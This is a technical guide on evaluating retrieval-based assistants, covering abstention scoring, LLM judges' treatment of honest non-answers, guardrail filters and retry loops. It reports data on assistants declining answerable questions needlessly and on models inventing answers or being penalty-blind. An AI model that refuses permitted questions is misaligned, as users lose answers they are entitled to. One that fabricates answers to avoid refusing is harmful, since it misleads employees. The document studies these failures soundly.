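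Even so, C does not judge well when to decline. An assistant that could identify the 32 questions it would get right among the 40 that C declines needlessly would have 70 right answers and 2 wrong ones. It would score 0.05 at a threshold of 0.9, more than double C's score.

Scores from different thresholds are not comparable. A perfect assistant, which answered all 80 answerable questions correctly and declined the rest, would score 0.20 at a threshold of 0.75 but only 0.08 at 0.9. Grading errors matter more at higher thresholds because the maximum score is lower, while marking one right answer as wrong still lowers the score by 0.01. At 0.75, two such errors in grading B would erase its lead over C.

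### When a refusal earns too much

A benchmark can also give too much credit for non-answers. In *Eywa*, a paper on Joshi's own memory system for AI agents, Joshi (2026) describes this fault in a scorer for LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations spread over many sessions. In Joshi's test set-up, the scorer could credit a refusal if the retrieved text didn't contain the exact words of the reference answer.

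That makes sense for LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions, where refusing is correct, but it is a mistake for the other 1,540, because the text may give the answer in different words. For example, if the reference answer is "40p a mile" and the handbook has "forty pence per mile", an assistant that retrieved the right page and replied "I found nothing" could get credit.

Joshi's correction, refusal-aware F1, gives 0 to any refusal of an answerable question and otherwise uses the usual F1 for word overlap with the reference answer. The paper doesn't report how much the original scorer inflated any system's results.

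The correction removes the undeserved credit but rewards guessing again. A wrong answer can't score below 0 and may share a few words with the reference, so guessing scores at least as well as declining. Joshi recommends tracking refusal rates alongside accuracy. Evaluators also need to count wrong answers, because a system can lower its refusal rate by making things up.

### Do models follow a rule stated in the prompt?

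A scoring rule can influence a developer's choices even if it never appears in the model's prompt. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to also state the rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. Without a stated penalty, a model has no basis for choosing between guessing and declining, and a model tuned to one hidden penalty will do badly under another. They concede that tests with no stated rule are closer to real use, since people rarely give a chatbot a confidence threshold. This objection is weaker for a handbook assistant, because the employer writes its instructions and can include a threshold.

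Evidence is mixed on whether models would follow a stated threshold. The four frontier models in the SimpleQA experiment declined more as the threshold rose from 0 to 0.9. But at 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below 0 without the safeguard, so they were still answering too often. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B also declined more as its instructed threshold rose. With no stated threshold, it tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%.

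Two other studies found that models barely respond to being told about penalties for errors. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told several frontier models about such penalties. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalties were so extreme that abstaining often would have been the right choice. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls frontier models "effectively penalty-blind" when penalties are stated in the prompt.

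Prompt wording may explain part of the disagreement. The prompts in the SimpleQA experiment offered credit for declining, while those in the two studies with negative results stated penalties for errors. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the reward for abstaining had more influence than any other part of its prompt. But a small check by Kalai and colleagues suggested that the two wordings work about equally well, so this explanation is uncertain.

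The *I-CALM* prompt sets the score at 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering is worthwhile above 70% confidence. The prompt also includes a request for the model's confidence and a list of principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Zong and colleagues asked for the model's best guess after each abstention to find out whether it had declined the right questions. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects.

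| Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Would-be errors it declined | Right answers it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simply answer | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% |
| *I-CALM* | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% |

Plain permission to say "I don't know" made the model decline more than half of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. It led the much smaller Llama 3 8B to answer only 0.2% of questions. The *I-CALM* prompt produced more selective refusals, but GPT-5 mini still didn't follow the stated payoffs. Based on the published rates, it earned about 0.34 per question, compared with 0.40 for declining every question and about −0.05 for simply answering.

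*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows why a high abstention rate can be misleading. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models with the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Some prompts also included an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions the models declined.

| Prompt | No rule stated | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
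|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a huge effect, and the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models declined slightly *less* often when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. One version also made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a stricter one. A model that followed the rule and whose confidence stayed the same would never do this.

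Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they didn't have to estimate it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.04. Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, did little better when choosing whether to answer. With the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by between −0.6 and +4.8 percentage points.

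These results don't carry over directly to a handbook assistant. Moon's models are much smaller than the frontier models, and the SimpleQA, PopQA and Moon experiments used short factual questions without supplied documents. It may be easier for a model to detect that a page doesn't mention contractors than to judge how reliably it can recall an obscure fact. Newer models may also follow stated rules better. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that writing "answer only if you are 90% sure" produces a 90% threshold. A quick check is to run the same questions with stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The assistant should decline more questions at 0.9 and shouldn't answer any that it declined at 0.5.

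An alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. The software asks the model whether its draft answer is correct, uses labelled examples to convert the reply into a probability, and shows the answer only if the probability is above t. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers. Terven and colleagues compared such a filter with a separately trained selector for Qwen3-14B, averaging over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter (30.9% against 20.2%) and had a lower error rate (14.5% against 23.0%). On a second set of questions, however, the selector scored lower than it would have by declining every question.

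Moon had the same difficulty with a filter calibrated on TriviaQA. On PopQA, at a threshold of 0.75, the filter did worse than declining every question. A team that uses a filter should therefore calibrate it on its own users' questions.

### One number or several

To use a single score, a team has to decide how bad an error is. Without one, people can prefer A for its 70 right answers or C for its 2 wrong ones without having to defend the trade-off. The joint score from Peng and colleagues also makes the trade-off explicit, because its weights are stated openly. A single score is also practical when a team has to choose among dozens of prompts.

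But very different systems can get similar scores. Under CRAG, A gets 0.40 and C gets 0.36, although A misleads 30 employees and C misleads 2. At a threshold of 0.9, B gets −0.02, close to the 0 that an assistant would get for declining every question. A developer would need the separate figures to know whether to improve the search, make the assistant more cautious or make it less cautious.

| Figure, for 100 questions | A | B | C |
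|---|---|---|---|
| Average relevance of the answers given | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 30% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Justified abstentions | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Needless abstentions | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The wrong answers show A's problem, and the needless abstentions show C's. The relevance figure would fall if an assistant started giving off-topic answers.

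The best arrangement is to publish the separate figures, fix the threshold in advance and use a combined score for the final choice. Anyone who disagrees with the threshold can then recalculate the score from the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and declined questions. For these three assistants, B scores highest at any threshold between 0 and 0.8, so most employers could choose it without agreeing on exactly how bad an error is.

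The report should also define what counts as declining. Moon compared a judge that read the whole reply with a rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. The judge counted 20% of one model's replies as abstentions, while the rule counted 1%. With a gap that large, switching from one method to the other could change the scores more than changing the threshold.

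## Testing the scorer on honest non-answers

A relevance scorer can have good published accuracy and still give every honest "I don't know" a failing score, because many published tests contain few such replies or none. A team that wants to know how its scorer treats these replies will probably have to run its own test.

### What published accuracy figures leave out

Snowflake tested the TruLens relevance judge, running on GPT-4o, with questions from HotpotQA, a dataset with known answers. Half of the examples paired a question with its true answer, and the rest paired a question with the answer to a different one. The judge's precision was 0.99, so nearly every answer it labelled relevant was a true one. Its recall was 0.66, so it rejected about a third of the true answers. MLflow's relevance judge performed about as well.

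Snowflake attributes these results partly to the simplicity of the data, and an answer to a different question is easy to reject. The test contains no deliberate abstentions, caveats or corrections. The TruLens rubric gives "I don't know" a zero, so adding abstentions would have made the judge look more accurate if Snowflake had labelled them irrelevant and less accurate if it had labelled them acceptable.

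*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how 25 judges respond to reworded instructions, but deliberately left out factual questions whose only defensible answer is a refusal. That exclusion makes sense for a test that needs a clear true or false label for each statement, but it means the results don't show how stable the judges are on refusals.

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Employees of a telecoms company wrote 96 questions in French about its internal documents, including 15 that the documents don't answer. A RAG system built on GPT-3.5 replied to all of them, and two evaluators marked each reply from 1 to 5. Their marks correlated at 0.85. Under the rubric, an "I don't know" gets 3 when the reference answer has the information, a factually incorrect reply gets 2 and an off-topic reply gets 1. The rubric doesn't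 cover correct abstentions, which presumably earned a 5.

Brabant compared these marks with scores from Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik. RAGChecker's measures matched the human marks best, especially the one that measures how much of the expected information a reply contains. Measures of faithfulness and hallucination matched them only weakly, which Brabant expected because these measures don't use the reference answer. METEOR, an older measure that some consider obsolete, did surprisingly well. The margins of error are wide because there were only 96 questions, and Brabant did not set out to rank the four libraries.

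The study gives no separate result for the 15 unanswerable questions, and you can't infer one from an overall correlation. Suppose people score 54 good answers and 15 correct abstentions at 5, and 27 wrong answers at 2. A metric that matches these scores on every answer but gives every abstention a 1 would have a correlation of 0.57 with the human scores. It would look mediocre overall, even though it is perfect on answers and wrong on every abstention.

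Brabant also warns that a metric could correlate with human marks just by detecting which questions are easy. Such a metric would give every system the same score and be useless for choosing between them. To avoid this, Brabant suggests including at least two systems. Comparing several replies to the same question also works.

### Reliable judges can still be wrong

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges, which compared pairs of replies from three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the judges' raw agreement with people was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Some of that gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. Some judges' rankings changed by as many as 14 places between benchmarks, so a good result on somebody else's test is weak evidence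 of how well a judge will do on handbook questions.

Consistency doesn't guarantee accurate scoring either, since a relevance judge that gives every "I don't know" a zero is perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when it saw the same pair again (a reliability of 0.992), but it favoured one position, choosing the reply there about 69% of the time.

Several judge models can also agree with one another but not with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, compared how three judge models and three human annotators rated the comprehensiveness of an analysis. Agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each model's correlation with the average human mark was only 0.16 to 0.33. No model could have matched that average closely, because the people barely agreed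 among themselves, but the models' agreement was clearly not evidence that they were right.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) require a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit changes only the wording, and to change it when an edit alters what the judge is meant to measure. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. With thresholds set to make them similarly steady, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of meaningful ones. They were worse at detecting that a claim had become more confident, for example by losing a hedge, than that it covered more cases.

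A judge scoring answers about a handbook has to handle similarly small changes in wording. If the handbook doesn't mention leave for contractors, "I found no leave for contractors in the handbook" is honest, but "Contractors get no leave" is an invention.

Giving the judge the passages may not be enough. In *Does Context Matter?* (2025), 18 models chose between pairs of replies by assessing them against supplied text. The best, OpenAI's o1, barely reached 55% on a measure that requires a consistent choice. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) ran 14 open models on the same benchmark and found them only slightly better than chance before further training. The open models were fairly small and o1 is old, so a current frontier model may do much better.

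The labels in a test can also be wrong. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted a false fact in the passages given to an answering model, then asked three judges to check its answer against the original passages. Refusals and replies that reported conflicting evidence accounted for 176 of the judges' 209 apparent false alarms. This pattern may not reflect a bias against honest non-answers, because a reviewer examined 25 of the apparent false alarms and found that none was genuine. In 22 of them, the judge had found a real error. The labels recorded only whether a reply repeated the planted fact, while the judges checked for any error. Because one person reviewed a targeted sample, the review helps explain the false alarms but can't reliably estimate how many were mislabelled. A test of non-answers needs labels that match the decision the team wants the scorer to make.

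### A test with 400 judgements

The following test uses 40 questions and five written replies to each:

1. Choose 40 questions that users have asked and the documents answer.
2. Prepare two sets of passages for each question, one that contains the answer and one that doesn't.
3. Write a right answer, an invention, an honest non-answer, an evasive non-answer and an off-topic reply.
4. Pair each reply with both sets of passages, which makes 40 × 2 × 5 = 400 cases.
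5. Have two people label the cases without seeing the scores.
6. Run the scorer on all 400 and compare its verdicts with the labels.

The table shows the five replies to one question and the verdicts an employer would probably want.

| Reply to "What is the mileage rate?" | Passages give the rate | Passages don't give it |
|---|---|---|
| It is 40p a mile. | Pass | Fail, because nothing supports it |
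| It is 55p a mile. | Fail | Fail |
| I found no mileage rate in the handbook. | Fail, because it is needless | Pass |
| Travel costs vary, and the company reviews them often. | Fail | Fail |
| Train fares need a receipt. | Fail | Fail |

The test includes invented answers, such as "55p", to show whether the score would rank them above an honest non-answer, though passing them isn't a fault in a relevance judge.

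Removing an answer from the documents takes more than deleting the passage marked as its source. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, found that 28% to 72% of search results lacking the marked document still contained the answer, often in a neighbouring part of the same page. The share was higher for better search methods. Franzone and colleagues reduced this risk by removing the supporting passage's whole topic group and filling the space with other passages. If section 5.7.3 held the answer, they removed every section beginning with 5.7. For the handbook, this means removing the whole section on travel expenses. Somebody should still read the remaining passages to check that the answer is gone.

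The honest and evasive replies written for the test should be about the same length. If all the evasive replies are long and the honest ones short, a judge can do well by preferring short replies. Chen and colleagues found that a program using only surface features could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets. The honest replies should also vary. Some can name the missing information, while others can use a stock sentence such as the one prescribed by *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of how closely judges match people: "The documents are missing some of the information required to answer the question." A scorer that rebuilds the question from the answer may give these two kinds of reply quite different scores.

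The two labellers see the question, the passages and one reply at a time, in random order, without the intended category or the scorer's mark. They record what kind of reply it is and whether it is acceptable given those passages. At half a minute per case, each labeller needs a little over three hours. For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal expert marked 323 answers blind in a similar way, which showed that the judge was about half a point too strict but ranked the models correctly. That expert saw the same answer text as the judge, but the labellers here need the passages even if the judge doesn't get them.

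People can usually agree on whether a reply declines. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests AI agents in situations where they sometimes should not act, three annotators all agreed on 91.5% of 200 replies. Telling an honest non-answer from an evasive one is probably harder. If the two labellers disagree about a reply and can't settle it through discussion, the team should rewrite the reply or leave it out.

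The judge should get the same input as in normal use, with the same pass mark. In *MARO*, identical answers received different scores when the judge was given a different record of the steps that led to them. If the judge normally sees only the question and answer, its input is identical in both halves of the test. Any difference between its marks for the same reply is then noise, so the test also checks the judge's consistency.

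### Calculating the false penalty rate

To find the false penalty rate, take the 40 honest non-answers whose passages lack the answer and divide the number that fail by 40.

The second figure to report is the share of evasive replies that pass. Either rate is easy to improve by making the other worse. For example, a scorer that fails every non-answer lets no evasions through, but it also penalises every honest non-answer.

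A single accuracy figure could hide a scorer's failure to pass justified abstentions. Only 80 of the 400 cases are labelled as passes, made up of the 40 right answers and the 40 justified abstentions. A scorer that failed all 40 abstentions and made no other mistake would match the labels in 90% of cases. Its kappa would be 0.62, which people often call substantial agreement, but its false penalty rate would be 100%. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) similarly measures a judge separately under each of eight conditions.

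Rates from a small test are uncertain. If n is the number of replies, p the share that failed and z is 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Honest non-answers that failed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 40 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 4 of 100 | 4% | 2% to 10% |

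So 40 questions are enough to show that a scorer has a serious problem, but not to measure it precisely. If none of n replies fails, a quick upper limit on the failure rate is 3 ÷ n, which Selvam and Ghosh used for their 25 reviewed cases. The limit is 7.5% for 0 failures in 40 and 3% for 0 in 100.

A team can reach 100 honest non-answers by adding 60 questions, each with one set of passages and one reply. This requires only 60 extra judgements, because the team doesn't have to run the whole test on the new questions. Writing more versions of the original 40 replies is less useful, because replies to the same question tend to pass or fail together. Similarly, the 80 evasive cases contain only 40 different replies, so they give little more information than 40 cases would if the judge doesn't see the passages.

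### Repeating the test

The first repeat should reword the honest and evasive replies without changing their meaning. "I found no mileage rate in the handbook" might become "The handbook doesn't seem to give a mileage rate." If one passes and the other fails, the score depends on phrasing, as it did for hedged answers in the EMBER tests. Scoring the original replies twice before rewording them is worthwhile, because a judge may also give identical text different scores.

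Bellibatlu and colleagues made this correction when they reworded the instructions to judges. They subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself under the same wording from its disagreement across two wordings. After the correction, rewording reduced agreement by about 3 percentage points when judges chose the more relevant of two passages, and by 18 points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. A team that rewords its judge prompt could therefore see scores change even though the rule hasn't.

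The second repeat should use a judge model from a different family. Changing the judge removed one model's apparent lead in Mohammadi's study, and it could also make a false penalty rate disappear. The team should compare the judges on the same replies, as Selvam and Ghosh did. They found no clear sign that judges overlooked planted errors more often in answers from their own model, so using the same model to answer and judge doesn't by itself invalidate the judge. If the two judges' false penalty rates are far apart, the team should report each rate as specific to that judge and rubric.

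If both judges fail the same honest replies, the rubric is the most likely cause, but the models may also share a blind spot. For this reason, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats overlap between judges' errors as part of reliability. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate that nine frontier judges from seven families provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. Adding a third or fourth judge is therefore a poor substitute for the human labels.

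Replies written for the test may also be easier or harder to judge than real ones. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* found that judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the flawed answers, although the ranking of the judges mostly stayed the same. After the main test, the team should label about 50 non-answers from its own system and check whether the scorer scores them similarly.

### What the result should change

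The table shows three invented results. Each count is out of 40. The right answers come from the half whose passages contain the answer, and the honest non-answers come from the other half.

| Scorer | Right answers failed | Off-topic replies passed | Honest non-answers failed | Evasive replies passed | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 40 | 0 | Put non-answers in a separate category |
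| Q | 2 | 1 | 12 | 5 | Change the rubric |
| R | 14 | 9 | 15 | 22 | Drop the score |

P scores answers well but treats non-answers as a separate category and gives them all a zero. The same rule can also affect scores other than relevance. In *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (2026), a comparison of search methods for scientific questions, the judge gave 0 on all six of its measures, including accuracy, to a reply that the available information was insufficient. The judge had not been shown the retrieved papers, so it had no way to check whether the reply was accurate.

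If P's judge isn't given the passages, a more lenient rubric would also make it pass needless abstentions, so the team should first detect non-answers and then score them with answerability labels. The team should do the same for a scorer that passes every non-answer, whether honest or evasive.

The detector needs its own check, because counting evasive answers as abstentions would give them credit they don't deserve. The judge in *AgentAbstain* disagreed with most of the annotators on four replies, and each time it labelled the reply an abstention when they did not. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, 10 of the 16 disagreements went the same way, though that split could easily be chance. The *AgentAbstain* judge also missed partial abstentions at first, and its developers had to add them to its instructions.

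Q usually distinguishes honest non-answers from evasive ones, but not reliably. The developer should read Q's explanations for the 12 failures. If most of those replies used the stock sentence and didn't name the missing information, the developer can add a rule and an example for that case to the rubric. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, recommend a more detailed rubric and step-by-step reasoning for one kind of inconsistency, and a five- or seven-point scale for another. A pass-or-fail mark is simpler but may not make the scores stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the marks for coherence from five to two, and it remained their least stable task.

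The new rubric needs to be tested on new questions, because a developer who adjusts the wording until the original 40 honest replies pass may have fitted it to those replies. The evasive replies also need to be scored again, because a rule that stops penalising honest non-answers can easily let evasions pass too.

**A dropped score.** R fails about a third of right answers and passes nearly a quarter of off-topic replies, so it does badly at its main task. It also passes 25 honest non-answers and 22 evasive ones, too small a difference to be useful. It is reasonable to try a better rubric or a stronger judge once. If that doesn't help, moving non-answers to a separate category won't either, because the marks for ordinary answers are unreliable too. The TruLens judge also failed about a third of true answers in Snowflake's test, although it rejected almost all the off-topic ones. A team that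 uses it should check the first column on its own questions.

The acceptable false penalty rate depends on what happens to a reply that fails. The team should choose the limit before running the test. If the top of the confidence interval must be no higher than 10%, the scorer can wrongly fail at most 4 of 100 honest replies, or none of 40.

Norman and colleagues note that suppliers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it. A team can keep the 40 honest and 40 evasive replies as a short test and rerun it every month and after any change to the judge or its prompt.

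## Using relevance scores to block or retry answers

Software that acts on a relevance score may replace a low-scoring reply with a standard message, ask the model for another, or generate several and keep the highest-scoring one.

### Amazon Bedrock's check

Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications on language models, has a filter that scores replies for both groundedness and relevance. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes how it works:

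1. The application submits the retrieved passages, the user's question and the model's reply.
2. The check returns two scores for the reply, one for grounding and one for relevance.
3. The developer sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99. A minimum of 1 would block everything, so Bedrock doesn't allow it.
4. If either score is too low, Bedrock blocks the reply and shows a message that the developer wrote in advance.

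AWS uses different relevance thresholds in different places. It suggests 0.7 as a starting point for some uses. Its launch announcement, *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations and safeguard apps* (2024), uses 0.5, and the sample code in AWS's *Contextual Grounding* uses 0.8. A reply that scores 0.6 would pass only at the launch announcement's threshold.

The check comes in two tiers. Classic, the default, lowers the grounding score for anything the passages don't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. Standard supports replies that contain reasoning or conversation, and AWS says it scores replies more consistently when they express the same meaning in different words. The same reply can get a different score in each tier, so a team that switches has to retest its thresholds. It should also check the tier after every update, because one that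 omits the tier setting returns the filter to Classic.

Bedrock checks relevance chunk by chunk, and one relevant chunk makes the whole reply relevant. AWS doesn't define a chunk, but it is presumably a stretch of the reply. If so, the honest partial answer about mileage should pass because it gives the rate, even though it also says that information about electric cars is missing. A one-sentence abstention has no other sentence that could make it pass. When an application streams a reply, the check may mark it irrelevant only after the user has read it.

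### No published test of an honest non-answer

AWS's documentation gives no example of an honest non-answer, and nobody seems to have published a test or user report showing how the check scores one. AWS's definitions don't settle the question either. The reply "I found nothing in the handbook about leave for contractors" is on the right subject, but it doesn't answer the question, and AWS's explanation of the one-chunk rule describes a relevant reply as one that "has the answer to user's query". The grounding score is also uncertain, because no page of the handbook states that the assistant found nothing, so the Classic tier could count the sentence as unsupported.

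AWS's sample code comes close to testing how relevance scores treat an honest refusal. It loads the rules of Dungeons & Dragons and sends a model a question about where elves should go if they arrive in Paris. The best reply is that the rules don't mention Paris, but the published page doesn't include the model's reply or its scores.

The published successes involve answers containing information that wasn't in the source text. In *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications*, Gupta (2024) gave a model text from an Amazon shareholder letter and asked what the company was doing in quantum computing, which the text didn't cover. The model described a real Amazon product from memory. The reply was relevant but scored 0.01 for grounding, so Bedrock replaced it with the preset message. An employer would want the same if its assistant made up a leave figure. In its launch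 announcement, AWS says the filter catches over 75% of hallucinated responses, but doesn't describe the test.

*NeMo Guardrails* (2023), which introduced a toolkit for adding checks to chatbots, used 20 questions with false premises, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. Any reply that didn't recognise the question as unanswerable counted as a failure. The toolkit's check intercepted 70% of these questions for one old model. A test like this measures how many invented answers a filter stops, but not how many honest replies it blocks.

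The nearest evidence on honest replies comes from a different scorer. A personal project, f-ascend, published scores for 20 replies to questions about Bedrock, with column names that match those of Ragas. All five replies that contained "I don't know" got 0 for answer relevancy. One explained that the passages called Bedrock a "fully managed service" but didn't mention whether it was serverless. Three other replies also got 0, including one explaining that the passages didn't suggest Bedrock makes private company data public and in fact indicated the opposite. The remaining 12 scored at least 0.87. A filter using these scores would have blocked all eight replies that got 0 at any of AWS's three thresholds, although seven of them had full marks for faithfulness.

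Good replies can fail Bedrock's grounding check for other reasons. Caylent's *Evaluating Contextual Grounding in Agentic RAG Chatbots with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes the consultancy's work for a legal services firm. The check did well on short, isolated questions but often gave well-grounded replies low scores in longer conversations, even when the application supplied the earlier turns. Caylent gives no figures. AWS warns that the Classic tier doesn't support conversational uses, so Caylent may have been using the check outside its intended range.

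A team can test its own settings without affecting users. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode, which reports what the filter would have caught but takes no action. Bedrock can also score a prewritten reply without calling a model, so the team can submit the 40 honest and 40 evasive replies from its scorer test, each with its question and the passages that lack the answer, and see which would pass at each threshold. If no threshold separates the two groups, the relevance filter shouldn't handle non-answers.

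### LLM Guard's scanners

LLM Guard, from the security company Protect AI, has a simpler relevance filter, meant to keep replies on the subject of the prompt. According to Protect AI's *Relevance Scanner*, the filter converts the prompt and the reply into embeddings and compares their cosine similarity with a threshold, which is 0.5 in the example. In Protect AI's illustration, someone asks what mitochondria do in a cell and gets a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. Embeddings should catch an error that large, and the method is quick because it doesn't need a language model to judge the reply.

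The method compares meaning as a whole, so the wording of an abstention probably matters a lot. "I don't know" has almost nothing in common with "How much parental leave do contractors get?" and may score below 0.5. "I found nothing in the handbook about parental leave for contractors" repeats most of the question and should score much higher. The evasive answer "Parental leave for contractors depends on many things" should also score much higher, while a correct answer of "Ten days" might fail because it doesn't mention leave. These are predictions based on how the method works, and a developer can check them in a few minutes. Asking the assistant to name the missing information is a good idea in any case, because it also helps the employee.

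LLM Guard's other relevant tool detects refusals. Protect AI's *No Refusal Scanner* explains that a refusal can help show when somebody is using a prompt to try to force a model to produce harmful output. The standard version uses a trained classifier, and a lighter one uses simple rules. Protect AI calls refusals important safety mechanisms, so the scanner isn't meant to penalise them.

An application that blocks every reply the scanner flags might replace "I won't help with reading someone else's email" with an error message, which makes nobody safer because the model had already declined. The scanner may also flag honest abstentions. One of Protect AI's examples of a refusal is "I'm unable to provide that information", which an assistant could also write when the handbook lacks the answer. It is better to use the flag as a reason to look at the prompt and leave the reply alone.

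### What a generic message hides

Suppose a contractor asks about parental leave and the assistant replies, "The handbook covers employees, not contractors." The contractor learns that the assistant understood the question, that rewording it won't help, and that the answer is probably in their own contract. If a filter replaces the reply with "Sorry, I can not respond to this", the message in AWS's sample code, the contractor learns none of this and may keep rewording the question or conclude that the subject is off limits.

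A generic message also gives developers less information. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot the "Sorry, I am unable to assist you..."* covers a similar message in Bedrock's document search service and lists six possible causes, including missing documents, an unclear question, search settings that are too narrow, and security filters. The administrator has to check them one at a time. A reply that named the missing policy would have pointed to the first cause.

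A better preset message helps a little. "I couldn't produce an answer that passed our checks, but the handbook may still cover this" is at least accurate. Some filters, such as the one described in *Context validation (relevance)*, can also start a scripted passage when they block a reply, which could offer to pass the question to HR. But someone has to write these messages before the question arrives, so they can't describe the particular gap.

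### How a retry loop handles "I found nothing"

Other systems respond to a low score by trying again. LangChain's *Self-RAG* is a tutorial for building such a loop in LangGraph, a library for multi-step workflows. It simplifies a research method in which a model learns to grade its own searches and answers. The loop has five steps:

1. Search the documents.
2. Grade each passage for relevance and discard those that fail. If none is left, reword the question and search again.
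3. Write an answer from the remaining passages.
4. Grade whether the passages support the answer. If not, write another from the same passages.
5. Grade whether the answer resolves the question. If not, reword the question and search again.

Retrying can improve a poor first answer. In an example from *Self-Reflective RAG with LangGraph* (Gola, 2024), a user asked how different types of agent memory work. The first answer was supported but not fully useful. The loop reworded the question, discarded one of the four passages it found, and produced an answer that passed both grades.

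The same loop can end with an honest non-answer only if the last grader happens to accept one. If the handbook doesn't cover leave for contractors, every passage may fail at step 2, and the assistant never writes a reply. If a general page about leave passes, the assistant may correctly decline at step 3, but the grader at step 4 could reject the reply because no passage states that the information is missing. If the reply passes step 4, the grader at step 5 will probably reject it, because "I found nothing" doesn't resolve the question. Mistral AI's *Adaptive RAG with Langchain*, a similar pipeline, instructs the model to say when it doesn't know the answer. A grader like the one at step 5 would penalise a reply that followed this instruction.

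The tutorial's loop also sets no limit on attempts. LangGraph has a general limit on steps, described in LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, and stops with an error when a workflow reaches it. So the contractor will probably get either an error or the first answer that passes both graders.

Rewording the question adds another risk, because the tutorial's code replaces the original question with the new one, which the graders then use. "How much parental leave do contractors get?" might become "What is the parental leave policy?" A reply giving the employees' entitlement would be supported by the handbook and would resolve the new question, but it wouldn't answer what the contractor asked. Grading the final answer against the original question avoids this.

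### How retries select inventions

Suppose an assistant honestly declines an unanswerable question 90% of the time and makes up an answer the other 10%. If the software rejects every non-answer and accepts the first invention, the chance of an invention within n independent attempts is:

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

A groundedness check would catch some of the invented answers. The last column shows the results if it catches three quarters of them, close to the figure AWS gave at launch, and the system retries after each catch.

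| Attempts allowed | Invention accepted, no groundedness check | Invention accepted, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 27% | 7% |
| 5 | 41% | 12% |
| 10 | 65% | 22% |

With 20 unanswerable questions and no groundedness check, about 2 employees would get an invented answer without retries, 8 with five attempts and 13 with ten. The model behaves the same way in each case, but the software keeps discarding honest replies until it gets a dishonest one. The groundedness check reduces the harm considerably, but ten attempts with it are still worse than one attempt without it.

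Repetition can also be used to make a system more reliable. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, prove that repeating a task and having a judge pick out the correct responses can make errors rare. If p is the chance that a response is correct, and the judge accepts correct responses at rate a and incorrect ones at rate b, the share of accepted responses that are wrong is:

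$$\frac{(1-p)\,b}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

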